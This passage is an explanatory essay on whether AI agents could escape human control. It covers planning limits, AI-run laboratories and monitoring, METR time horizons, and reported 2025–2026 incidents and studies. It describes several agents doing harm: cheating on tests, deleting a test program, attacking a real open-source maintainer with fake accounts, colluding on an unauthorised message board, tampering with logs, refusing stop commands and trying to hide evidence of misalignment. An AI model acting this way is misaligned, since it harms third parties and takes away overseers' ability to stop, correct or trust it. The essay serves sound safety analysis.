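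Some arguments relied on a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver has to determine whether any combination of true and false values for n variables satisfies a list of conditions. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, so each extra variable doubles the work. As Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, the hypothesis was that the time needed in the worst case grows exponentially with n.

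In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the exponential time hypothesis, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported on their blog, *Computational Complexity*. According to Aaronson (2026), the model's algorithm runs in time that grows roughly as exp(n/√log n), so the exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. An Anthropic model also found an algorithm that refutes the hypothesis, which the company published in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Any argument that used the hypothesis to limit what a planner could compute has lost that support.

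The new algorithms don't make planning faster in practice, though. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The refutation is more useful as a warning against concluding that something is impossible because people have long failed to do it. The nanotechnology entrepreneur's argument rested partly on such a failure, since 80 years of research had produced no simple and accurate method for the relevant chemistry.

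Hardness results also apply to the worst case, which a planner may never face. Scheduling power stations is NP-hard, yet grid operators get a good schedule within 15 minutes. An agent trying to take over needs only one workable plan, so it can avoid whatever it cannot predict. For example, it could design machine parts that are large, rigid and slow enough to simulate reliably with much less computation. The entrepreneur agreed that this was possible. The agent could also use technology that already exists.

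titotal had asked whether an AI could guess someone's password on the first try after a week of conversation. If the password was the name of a childhood cat, the conversation might contain no clue to it. One reader replied that the AI would look for a flaw in the computer system instead. Another pointed out that AI assistants as capable as the best human experts must be possible, because such experts exist. If people relied on deceptive assistants that coordinated with one another, the assistants might gradually take control without inventing anything.

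titotal objected that nobody can refute the claim that a superintelligence would "figure something else out", so those who make it should show that a workable plan exists. This is a reasonable demand of anyone who predicts a takeover with confidence. It is a less reasonable standard for someone designing safeguards, who has to consider attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

### AI systems that direct laboratories

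An agent could also accept that it needs experiments and get people or robots to run them. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to an automated laboratory in Boston owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5 had to find a cheaper way to make a fluorescent protein that researchers use as a standard test. The method mixes bacterial extract with DNA and many other ingredients. OpenAI says this is hard to optimise by intuition because the ingredients interact and it isn't always obvious whether a small change will help.

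GPT-5 designed a batch of mixtures, robots tested them, and the model used the results to design the next batch. In six rounds over six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures. The best one made the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and produced 27% more protein per litre.

Before GPT-5 had seen the paper reporting the previous record, it proposed several of the ingredients that had made that record possible. But people also contributed a lot. They prepared and loaded the materials, reformulated ingredients that the robots were measuring inaccurately, and improved the DNA and the bacterial extract after the third round. Before the fourth, they gave the model internet access and the paper on the previous record. Results then improved sharply, but we can't tell how much of the gain came from GPT-5's planning.

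The experiment also supports titotal's point about prediction. The cheapest mixture produced 3.04 grams of protein per litre in a small tube but only 0.29 in the tiny wells of a test plate. A planner that considered only the ingredients would have missed this roughly tenfold difference, which Smith and colleagues think came mainly from differences in oxygen supply and surface-to-volume ratio.

*AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026) describes a similar prototype built by Google. The prototype's software keeps a digital copy of the laboratory bench and checks each instruction for problems such as collisions before a robot carries it out. In a search for molecules that recognise the muscle protein myoglobin, the system picked one that looked better than the rest, but a control experiment showed that it did not recognise the target. The system changed its design rules, and the next round went better.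 Without the control, it would have built on a false result. An agent that relied on thought alone might do the same at any step of a long plan.

Such laboratories are spreading. Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026) describes a robot scientist that forms hypotheses about yeast, proposes experiments to test them and learns from the results. Sisson's *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (2026) reports on others that work around the clock on problems from battery chemistry to cancer therapies. These systems still depend on people. At Google, scientists review the molecular sequences, check the plans and supervise the robots.

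### Noticing the experiments

Overseers can monitor an agent's experiments and withhold what it needs to run them. In Ginkgo's laboratory, software rejected any design that broke its rules on ingredients, volumes and layout. GPT-5 requested ingredients that were not on the list, and people decided which to buy. The model also kept a laboratory notebook in plain English. In Riddle (2026), *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments*, Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty recalls seeing the first entry as a "really wild moment". A dishonest agent could write misleading entries, but they would have to match the materials it used and the results the instruments recorded.

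The work filled 480 plates. If each plate had given staff an independent 1% chance of noticing something suspicious, they would have had a 99% chance of noticing at least once. titotal therefore suggests that monitoring for experiments run by AI systems could be an important safety measure. Developers might also notice the planning itself, since a model that secretly spent half its computation simulating proteins would be slow at its real work.

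That 1% is optimistic if the experiments look like ordinary research. Companies already want AI systems to design new materials and medicines, and an agent could learn what it needed from projects its owners had approved and funded, leaving staff no suspicious plates to find. As automated laboratories take on more of the work, fewer people will handle the materials, and each laboratory will run more experiments than anyone can examine closely.

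In terms of the six conditions, chemistry limits how much an agent can achieve by planning alone, makes the agent depend on reach and resources in the physical world, and gives people a better chance of detecting it early. None of this limits what the agent could eventually build. People developed aircraft, antibiotics and computer chips by testing and correcting designs, without solving the underlying equations exactly. An agent with its own laboratories could do the same, and would need less time if its designs failed less often than people's.

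## What AI agents did in tests in 2025 and 2026

An agent whose designs rarely fail needs fewer experiments and has less to hide. Evaluators now measure how often real AI agents' plans succeed. They have also recorded what agents do when they can't finish a task the way people intended.

### How well current agents plan

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gives agents software tasks and compares the results with the time human experts need. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR expects the agent to succeed half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks the agent can complete, not how long it can work alone. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), horizons have doubled about every 4.3 months since 2023.

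Agents can handle only much shorter tasks when they have to be reliable. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 289 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Some of the gap may come from the curve METR fits to its results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Applying both adjustments in full would give Opus 4.5 horizons of 188 and 54 minutes, which is still a large gap.

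Newer models have outgrown the test. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden information about the expected answer. Its horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
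| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Only five of its 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. The tasks are also self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier work.

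Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR has found that time horizons in other domains have grown at similar rates but are very different in length, and it expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

Success is uneven even among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, an older model, has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completes about a third, always fails another third, and sometimes completes the rest.

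METR's human experts are skilled, but they know no more about a task's background than a new employee would. An agent with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what someone who knows the job well does in a day. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people.

Agents can complete some technical tasks that take experts hours, and they tie with professionals in forecasting contests, but their results are uneven and get worse when the work is messy. Nobody has shown that agents plan better than humans across the wide range of domains that the argument for loss of control usually assumes.

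### Winning at chess without playing better

In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025) told AI agents to beat a chess engine. According to *SysAdmin*, a study of power-seeking by Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), some of the agents that were losing manipulated the game or disabled their opponent.

The chess engines that played at odds beat people by finding better moves. These agents were the weaker players, and they won by doing something other than playing chess. Unlike Stockfish, a general agent can consider any action its access to the computer allows. The instruction to win was a proxy objective. Whoever gives it presumably wants a game of chess, but it doesn't specify how to win.

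Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) assessed this experiment in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They thought it measured the right behaviour reasonably well but had doubts about the prompts and their lack of variation. The agents might have cheated less often with differently worded instructions.

AI agents also cheat at tasks other than chess. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. Much simpler systems cheat too. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised the researchers working on them. In one, a system sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game to fake success.

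### An attack on a real software project

Cheating on a test mostly harms the person who wants an accurate score. In July 2026, agents in an AISI test also acted against people who had nothing to do with the test.

AISI was testing models on two hacking challenges. According to its technical paper (quoted in Willison, 2026), agents carried out "sustained, unsanctioned activity" against real people and organisations from 25 to 28 July. AISI found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm to anyone.

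The researchers had made such behaviour easier. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), they had deliberately given the models internet access, turned off the safeguards against hacking, and not told the models to stay off the internet. AISI accepted that its test design was partly to blame. But in a statement quoted by The Record, it said that the agents' activity went further than it had expected and showed signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviors".

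At first AISI did not know whether the model had understood that its targets were real. It later replayed the scenario and published the results in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. When researchers asked the model separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Its behaviour was therefore probably not a simple misunderstanding, although a model that suspects a test may not believe what the testers tell it. In its own assessment that month, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

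Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The replays alone can't show whether these models have better aims or are better at recognising when someone is watching.

Anthropic has also examined four other incidents in which Claude models reached real systems during hacking tests. The evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. These cases are weaker evidence of conflict, because Claude had false information. Anthropic then ran an automated review of 9.2 million transcripts to look for similar cases. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Such incidents therefore seem rare, at least those that an automated review can detect.

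In the UK test, the activity went on for up to three days, and staff contained it about an hour after they discovered it, so most of the delay was probably in noticing it. An hour would be fast enough if an agent's attacks were failing, but an agent whose attacks succeeded could do a lot in three days.

### A message board shared by 1,200 agents

In a larger incident that month, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating it for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, and Greenblatt (2026) summarises the findings in a post with the same title. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately communicated through an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked throughout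 the hacking test they were taking. They then spent days working together on ways to make the scoring program accept it, and tried to tamper with logs.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages. At ten seconds each, reading them would take a person about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks. People could not have supervised this exchange as it happened without other AI systems to filter it, and those systems would also have to be trustworthy.

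The agents were trying to get a better score, which is a narrow aim, and nothing in Greenblatt's summary suggests that they were trying to gain lasting power. But their efforts included breaking into another company and interfering with records that could have exposed them. Cohen's argument predicts similar behavior on a larger scale, since his agent seizes resources only to protect its reward.

### Seven models as system administrators

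These incidents became public because something had gone wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often agents seek power in ordinary work. Azarm, Wei and Nambiar tried to measure this by having seven models manage a Linux computer in an isolated environment. Each model did ten runs of ten tasks under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks.

Models could complete every task without extra power, although it might have looked useful. For example, one task was to create a user account that could only read certain records. A model that also gave itself unrestricted administrator rights would count as seeking power. The four conditions combined two warnings, each present or absent. One was that the model would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests, and the other was that people would check its work for shortcuts.

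An AI judge flagged 51 tasks as power-seeking, and human reviewers confirmed 40 of them, or 1.4% of the total. After this correction, the rates for individual models ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's rate may overstate its power-seeking, because it often started on later tasks that nobody had assigned yet, apparently through confusion. The threat of termination did not increase power-seeking. Before correction, the rate was 1% with that threat alone and 2% with neither warning.

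A low rate of power-seeking can still matter for an agent that does many tasks. If an agent had an independent 1.4% chance of seeking power in each task, it would have a 76% chance of doing so at least once in 100 tasks. The rate also rose with difficulty, from 1.0% in tasks that took a model at most five turns to 8.7% in tasks that took 16 to 20.

The estimate depends heavily on the AI judge. The judge flagged all 40 runs in which the researchers had explicitly told a model to seek power, but subtle cases are harder to spot. People checked only a sample of the 2,749 tasks that the judge rated harmless. If the judge was wrong about 1% of them, there were another 27 cases, and the true rate was 2.4%.

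More worryingly, the models often refused to stop when told to. In some runs, the researchers sent a security alert telling the model to abandon its task, along with a code from its original instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60–70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused to comply in about 40% of runs. Opus argued that the alert was a trick because it arrived as a user's message. GPT-5.2 demanded a signed message, although no procedure for signing messages existed.

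Azarm and colleagues recorded these refusals separately and did not count them as power-seeking. That seems to describe the motive correctly, since a model that obeyed every supposed emergency instruction would be easy to sabotage. But people control a system only if they can reliably stop it, and the stop instruction often failed even when it included the correct code. The researchers kept control because they could end the session themselves and the models could not prevent that.

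### What these failures required

None of this required planning beyond human level. After struggling for 15 turns to set up a server, GPT-5.2 deleted the program that would have tested it, which any dishonest programmer could have thought of doing. Ordinary fraudsters also create fake accounts. The Hugging Face incident is the least clear case, because 1,200 people could hardly have organised themselves within hours. But what was unusual about the agents there was their speed and numbers, and skilled human hackers also break into companies.

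A local failure of control, meaning one that people can still contain, therefore does not require a planning advantage. A badly specified goal, sufficient access and a gap in supervision can be enough. Persistence also seems to affect whether an agent cheats. Grok 4 Fast gave up on difficult tasks after four or five turns and never cheated, but it completed at most 43% of its tasks, compared with up to 75% for GPT-5.2. Developers who want agents that keep trying may get more cheating along with more finished work.

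The incidents also bear on whether people will get early warnings. Cohen expects few, because an agent with long-term aims should behave well while people can still switch it off. These agents misbehaved when people could easily stop them, so either they had no such aims or they misjudged what they could do without being stopped. So far this supports those who expect early failures to be small and visible, but it doesn't guarantee that later ones will be. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published by Planned Obsolescence, one of the Hugging Face investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last.

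### Nineteen studies of dangerous properties

Uuk and colleagues examined whether the research literature supports a more general conclusion. They chose 19 studies and eight properties that could contribute to active loss of control. Some studies covered several properties, so there were 25 assessments. For each, three researchers independently judged whether the study measured the right property, whether it covered enough of that property, and whether its results would apply outside the laboratory. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

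| Property | Assessments for and against | Overall judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Agency: acting and pursuing goals independently | 3 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication: making and maintaining copies of itself | 1 for, 1 against | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation: learning an unintended goal that fits the training | 1 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible |
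| Reward hacking: exploiting flaws in the reward | 2 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation: resisting shutdown | 2 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness: knowing and using facts about its own situation | 3 for, 3 against | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 for, 1 against | Weakly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence for loss of control itself as "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not how likely loss of control is. In most of the assessments, the evidence favoured the models having the dangerous property, but the experiments were often artificial. For example, in the studies of self-preservation, researchers put models in a staged crisis or told them that training would change their values. The models might have been playing a role or simply solving the problem they were given.

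Uuk and colleagues also chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking positive results. A sceptic can reasonably point out that they still found no strong evidence for any of the eight properties.

But the assessment covers models only up to mid-2025, and its most negative judgement looks dated. The strongest study in the collection found evidence against situational awareness, but a year later METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol. Bengio and colleagues also write in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now distinguish tests from real use more often.

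None of the 19 studies scored well on whether its results would apply outside the laboratory. Uuk and colleagues suspect that researchers could never responsibly run a realistic test of the most dangerous properties. Cohen and his co-authors made a similar argument in *Science*. The incidents of July 2026 were unintentionally more realistic because the targets were real, but they happened during tests of hacking ability, which are weak evidence of how the same models behave in an office.

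### Low risk because of limited ability

In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) estimated a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the company's own models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. In August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low.

The August rating was up from "very low" in Anthropic's previous report, although the company noted that the evidence could still support the lower rating.

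METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol focused more on the model's abilities than on its aims. METR thought current models pose little risk of a catastrophic loss of control more because their abilities are limited than because of their aims, and it expected aims to matter more as abilities improve. OpenAI had to approve the published evaluation, but METR said it did not change any of its conclusions because of this.

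The reason for a low risk matters because some reasons last longer than others. Suppose two companies each expect one successful attempt by an agent to escape control per year. At one company, agents try often but nearly always fail. At the other, they hardly ever try. The numbers are invented:

| Why the risk is low | Attempts per year | Success rate now | Successes now | Successes if half of all attempts work |
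|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents lack the ability | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 500 |
| Agents rarely try | 2 | 50% | 1 | 1 |

The two companies face the same risk today, but better planning would multiply the first company's risk by 500 and leave the second's unchanged. If METR is right about current models, their developers are probably closer to the first company. Better planning could also help agents avoid detection, an effect not included in the table.

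The risk need not rise this steeply. Developers can give agents better aims, restrict their access, or use more capable AI systems to monitor them. Each safeguard would have to improve quickly enough to replace the protection that agents' limited ability now provides.

An argument that an agent poses little risk because its abilities are limited becomes outdated as those abilities grow. In November 2025, METR judged that further development of OpenAI's models would pose low risk if trends held, based partly on projecting time horizons six months ahead. It could not rule out a sudden break in the trend. Even without one, a horizon that doubles every 4.3 months grows 2.6-fold in six months and almost sevenfold in a year. The argument also depends on a good measure of ability, and METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270.

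METR nevertheless found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become *more* worried, because those models could have learned to evade detection. Some of the incidents OpenAI reported already suggested attempts at evasion, including the model trying to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR concluded that ordinary tests before release cannot show whether a model has better aims or is just better at hiding bad ones, and that finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.
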